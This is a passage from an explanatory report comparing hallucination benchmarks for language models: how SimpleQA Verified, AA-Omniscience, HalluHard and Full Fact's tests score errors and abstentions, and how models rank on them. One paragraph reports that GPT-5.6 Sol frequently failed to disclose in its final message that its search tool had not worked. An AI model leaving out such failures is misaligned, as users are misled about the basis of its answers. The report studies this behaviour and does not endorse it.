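Some testers now use these questions to measure recall alone. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that until August 2026 it asked each question without added instructions. Under that method, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI then tried nine instructions on 12 models and adopted one that describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

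Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which suits its purpose because the original score mixes a model's knowledge with its caution. For example, a model that declines 82% of the questions may know many of the answers. However, Epoch AI's scores don't measure whether a model would abstain when a user needed it to.

### AA-Omniscience: 6,000 generated questions

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions closer to professional work than to trivia. Their original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or removed the ones that were ambiguous or tied to a particular document. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and GPT-5 revised it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in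 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The researchers also tested models from several developers to make sure the questions were hard enough.

The prompt before each question tells the model to give just the answer, and to make it clear if it doesn't know, because admitting this is better than answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues had argued that tests should state a penalty or confidence threshold, but this prompt gives neither, so a model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows the instruction as well as one that answers when it is at least 60% sure.

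Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies at launch. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it matched human grading better than the three other models they tried, including GPT-5. The grading could be strict about precision. If a question asks for a version of the software library NumPy and the stored answer is "1.5.0", "1.5" is wrong. But if a model replies that it doesn't know and then mentions two names, the reply counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right.

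The headline score was called the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Partially correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the numerator but count in the denominator. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0.

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in November 2025, and only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science.

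Among models with published weights, larger ones were generally more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This fits the earlier evidence that larger models store more facts, and suggests that whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer depends more on how developers train it than on its size.

### The choice of penalty

A full point off for each error sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Other penalties would have changed the order of the launch results. This table calculates the share of wrong answers from the published scores and rates, and then applies three penalties:

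| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 (the index) | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 scores well above Claude 4.5 Haiku when the penalty is half a point per wrong answer, but below it when the penalty is a full point. With a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Haiku scores highest of the four models. The prompt did not mention a penalty, so it is fair to apply different ones to the same answers.

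A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the index. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full point, so that a model that answered half the questions correctly and half incorrectly would score 25 rather than 0. In their tests, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

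The zero may be reasonable, because if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. A smaller penalty makes more sense for someone who checks every answer, and it would move a useless model well down the ranking. For medical or legal questions where nobody checks the answers, even a full-point penalty may be too small.

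### Version 1.1 and the current leaders

The best scores rose soon after launch. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. These figures imply that it got about 53% right and 40% wrong, so its lead came from answering more questions correctly rather than from abstaining more.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published from the first version, along with questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and fixed some faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, and the index is now called the net score.

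Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions changed. Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. If a tester removes 30 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its net score from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers.

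Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed these leaders in December 2026:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max): 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh): 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high): 64 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max): 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh): 78% | Claude Fable 5.2 (high): 77% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium): 4% | Gemini 4 Argon (high): 4% | LFM3-1.7B: 8% |

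The labels in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. With 3,000 questions, a net score near 67 has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the three Fable settings could easily be due to chance.

### How the best model can have a high hallucination rate

Fable's hallucination rate follows from its other two scores. It got 79% of the questions right, and its net score is 67, so it got about 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. That leaves 9% for abstentions and partially correct answers. The hallucination rate is therefore

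12 / (12 + 9) = 57%

The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. When Fable doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, but this group makes up only about one question in five.

When Gemini 4 Carbon fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time. At most about 4% of all its replies are therefore wrong, compared with about 12% of Fable's. Its accuracy must be well below Fable's. It is not among the top three, so its net score is at most 64, which with a 4% hallucination rate means an accuracy of at most about 65%. It therefore gives a full answer to many fewer questions than Fable, and almost all the answers it gives are right.

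In this table, the accuracy figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and LFM3-1.7B are hypothetical, and the other figures in those two rows follow from them and the published hallucination rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% correct | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 4% | 97% | 58 |
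| LFM3-1.7B, if 5% correct | 5% | 7.6% | 87.4% | 8% | 40% | −3 |

LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can't store many specialist facts. It can still have a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, even if most of the answers it gives are wrong.

Headlines about these rates are easy to misread. The headline of Martindale's (2026) *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* calls Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". This is true of its hallucination rate, but readers could take it to mean that Carbon is also the best source of answers. Gemini 3 Flash's 91% hallucination rate caused the opposite confusion. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest* explains that the rate did not mean that 91% of the model's answers were false. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time.

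Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If Carbon's accuracy is 60%, it scores higher than Fable when that penalty is more than about 1.8 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 65%.

Artificial Analysis also uses both measures in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which rewards abstention more than the test's own headline score does. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Fable gets about 7.9 + 2.1 = 10 points from this test. Carbon would need an accuracy of only about 52% to get as many points, but about 68% to match Fable's net score. A model that always abstained would get 5 points.

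Simhi and colleagues found that models also get some questions wrong when they have stored the answer. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion in Israel, in which models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. More reasoning might therefore be a better remedy than abstaining for some of the questions a model gets wrong.

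### Questions chosen to be hard for particular models

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both leave out questions that existing models found easy. This gives new models room to improve, but the scores don't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, is meant to be closer to ordinary use. It starts from questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, but it also keeps only the ones that models found difficult.

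Choosing questions this way can also be unfair to the models used to choose them. In an extreme case, two models each know the answers to 60% of a pool of questions, and whether one knows an answer is unrelated to whether the other does. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 60%.

Real models have much of the same knowledge, and SimpleQA's rule was much looser, so the effect should be smaller. Wei and colleagues looked for it by testing Claude models, which weren't used to choose the questions. These didn't do especially well either, so the questions seem to be hard for models in general. But this is a weak check, because the Claude models may have had less knowledge than GPT-4o.

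SimpleQA Verified offers better evidence. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three drops were statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher and o4-mini 2.9 points higher. Selection against particular models would produce roughly this pattern, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor of Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

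AA-Omniscience may be biased in a different way, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favour OpenAI's models and suggest using several models in future.

### Public and private questions

Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct model was trained on questions from SimpleQA Verified. All the questions are public, so the model's score can't be compared with its score on a private set.

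Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and publishes a sample. A model trained on the published questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

This result suggests that the public sample is as hard as the rest of the test. It is weaker evidence that the models were free of contamination. Artificial Analysis had removed the 600 questions it published in 2025, so the models had little or no chance to train on the new public set. The comparison will be more informative for models trained after October 2026. Testers will also need to look at each model separately, because one contaminated model would hardly change an average over 86 models.

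If a developer obtained the private questions as well, the comparison wouldn't detect the leak, because both scores would rise together and the gap would stay near zero.

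## HalluHard: longer conversations and web search

A good score on trivia or biographies might not carry over to workplace use, where someone may ask a chatbot about a legal rule or a piece of code, follow up on the reply and let the model search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to this kind of use, with three-turn conversations in which the model has to cite its sources.

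### Checking claims against their citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model has to say whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. Most of the legal questions come from an existing set. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from published guidelines. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000.

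After the tested model replies, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside coding, the grading works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the claims that have a citation, and the researchers sample five from each reply.
2. A search program looks for the cited source and other evidence, in up to five rounds.
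3. The program downloads the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and picks out the passages closest to the claim.
4. A model judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.

If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model writes that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real and the citation is correct, but the claim is false because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. SAFE, the LongFact checker, reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns, so it could miss an error like this.

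Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies by hand. HalluHard's judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the contents, compared with 94% and 82% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. All the claims came from replies to research questions, so the figures may differ for law and medicine.

### A different denominator

HalluHard's hallucination rate is the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of claims checked. This is close to 100% minus factual precision. The extraction step skips expressions of uncertainty, so abstentions hardly affect the rate.

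In the first section's hypothetical example, model A got 40 of its 100 answers wrong, so its rate by this method is 40% instead of 100%. Model B got 10 of its 65 answers wrong, so its rate is 15% instead of 22%.

For coding, the rate is the share of replies with at least one invented package, import or function call. This is harsh on long programs, just as marking a whole biography wrong for a single error would be harsh on long biographies. The judge reads the whole reply, because the model may have defined a function that looks invented a few lines earlier. HalluHard's overall score averages the rates for the four fields, so it mixes shares of claims with shares of replies.

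The rate also differs from the share of statements that are false, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Under the instructions for legal questions, a wrong year or page number is enough to reject a citation. A claim that its source only partly supports also fails. But the extraction step ignores false claims that have no citation, so a model could lower its rate by citing sources only for high-confidence claims.

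### Results

These are some of the hallucination rates in the paper. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
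| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |

Without search, a model has to recall both a fact and exactly where it was published, which helps explain the very high rates for research and medicine.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer. Models did best in the most widely used programming language. GPT-5 without reasoning, for example, made an error in 29% of its Python replies and 63% of its Scala replies. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is another case of models making more errors on rare knowledge, since Scala is much less common online.

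Reasoning helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% without reasoning and 26% at the highest reasoning setting, but it was higher at the medium setting (34%) than at the low one (29%). Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. The researchers point out that models tend to make more claims when they reason for longer, which creates more chances for error. But the rate is a share of claims, so extra claims raise it only if they are less reliable than the rest.

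In law, research and medicine, the rates rose from the first reply to the third. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own mistakes, because between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first replies to research questions reappeared later. But Zhao and colleagues had found that an error planted at the start of a biography hardly affected the rest. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model playing the user had instructions to be specific. Repeating the conversations with a corrected first reply would help separate the two explanations. In coding, the rates fell, probably because conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one function.

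### Obscure things and invented things

To find out when models abstain, Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about things that do not exist. One asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real artwork by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which the researchers made up.

Models tended to abstain when the artwork or research paper was invented and to give wrong answers when it was real but obscure. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls obscure facts a "dangerous middle zone". The model has seen a little about the subject, so the question looks answerable, and the model fills in missing details with likely ones. A test that uses only invented names can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with real but obscure people and works.

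### What search changes

Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Fan and colleagues could test only a few models with search, including these two, partly because their judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on coding rose slightly, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

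On research questions, the paper reports wrong references separately. Subtracting them from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misdescribe what it contains:

| Claims in replies to research questions | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Correct reference, unsupported content | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
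| Correct reference, supported content | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

Both models made far fewer reference errors with search. But GPT-5.2 still misdescribed a real source in 46% of its claims, almost the same share as without search. More of its references were correct, so the rate of misdescription among correct references fell from 66% to 49%. For Claude, that rate fell from 74% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that so many of these errors remain partly because the models could not open PDFs from their search results, so they may have described papers they had not read in full. They also point out that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a search tool that opens PDFs might reduce the gap.

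These errors matter because a correct reference makes a false claim more convincing. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss the mistake, which can be discovered only by reading the paper. Citations in PerplexityAI's early biographies also did not reliably indicate that a claim was accurate.

Search works much better on short trivia questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the highest possible score because some of the questions are faulty. A single web page can usually settle a SimpleQA question, while on HalluHard the model has to find several sources and describe each one accurately.

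A search tool can also stop working, and the model should then disclose that it could not look something up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using tasks that would normally need a search, with the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so the results don't show how often users encounter it.

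### What laboratories report about their own models

Developers publish factuality results in system cards, the safety reports that come with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered biographies and LongFact, both with search (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*) and without it (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). The table sets those results for GPT-5 with reasoning beside its HalluHard score:

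| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | under 2% | under 1% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| HalluHard, average | 64.8% | – |

GPT-5 can therefore have a hallucination rate of 2% or 65%, depending on the test, and neither figure estimates how often it misleads its users. LongFact's questions are about well-documented subjects, and a fact passes if the checker finds support for it anywhere. HalluHard's questions require specialist detail, and the support usually has to come from the source the model cited.

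OpenAI has also tested its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine gives these figures from the system card for GPT-5.2:

| Model, with reasoning | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rates in the first column are much closer to the LongFact and biography results than to HalluHard's, so those older tests may give a fair idea of error rates on everyday prompts. But a low error rate per claim can still mean a noticeable error rate per reply, as the second column shows. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer model isn't always more accurate.

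To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often Astra's replies contained any error and how often they repeated the reported error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination.

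Choosing conversations this way also puts earlier models at a disadvantage, as SimpleQA's questions may have done to GPT-4o. If some of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, it would probably repeat them, whereas Astra's typical errors would be missing from the set. The selection could therefore explain part of Astra's lead.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview relies more on sets of questions with known answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to that card, the model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic also used ECLeKTic, a Google test based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of these questions wrongly and was unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. Its hallucination rate, as defined in the first section, was therefore 18%. In another test, it rejected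 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Developers choose which test results to publish, and some also design the tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the FACTS tests and that a Google model came first. It adds that Google used outside data, kept some questions private and accepts models from other developers. These precautions make it harder to tune a model to the questions, but they don't remove Google's influence over what the tests measure.

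### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began an independent test of leading models in 2026. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the project asks the models the same questions every day and grades their answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

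The first results, in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover ten weeks. Staff graded repeated answers from several chatbots to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

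Most of the tests in earlier sections could not have found these faults. SimpleQA's rules, for example, exclude questions about benefit rates, which change, and about laws that differ between Scotland and England. HalluHard's medical and research questions come from older documents. But people who ask a chatbot about their rights need the current rule for where they live.

Asking every day also reveals errors that a single run can miss. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of seven. A test on one randomly chosen day will probably mark it correct, but one person in seven who asks it will get a wrong answer. The cause could be random word choice, a change in the search results or an update to the model. Semantic entropy can detect errors from random word choice by sampling several answers at once, but the other two causes show up only over time.

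With only 22 questions, Full Fact can describe kinds of failure but can't estimate how common each one is across everything people ask.

### Do different tests rank models the same way?

Few models appear in several of these tests with comparable settings. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have results on both the original AA-Omniscience and HalluHard without search. The AA-Omniscience figures below come from rounded scores, so they are approximate:

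| Model | AA-Omniscience: accuracy | AA-Omniscience: correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate | HalluHard: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 57% | 85% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 44% | 80% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 42% | 26% | 79.5% |

The models rank in the same order on HalluHard as they do by accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but in the reverse order to their ranking by AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and ranks last on HalluHard. The two benchmarks calculate their hallucination rates with different denominators. Haiku's rate on AA-Omniscience is low because it abstains on most questions it can't answer, which earns almost no credit on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues also saw much more abstention on short questions than in long replies, so a model that is cautious about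 trivia may be less cautious when someone asks for a detailed explanation with references.

Three models are far too few to establish a pattern, since two unrelated tests would put them in the same order one time in six. GPT-5 also ran at different reasoning settings in the two tests. Search can change the order too: on HalluHard, GPT-5.2's rate was six points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's without search but eight points higher with it.
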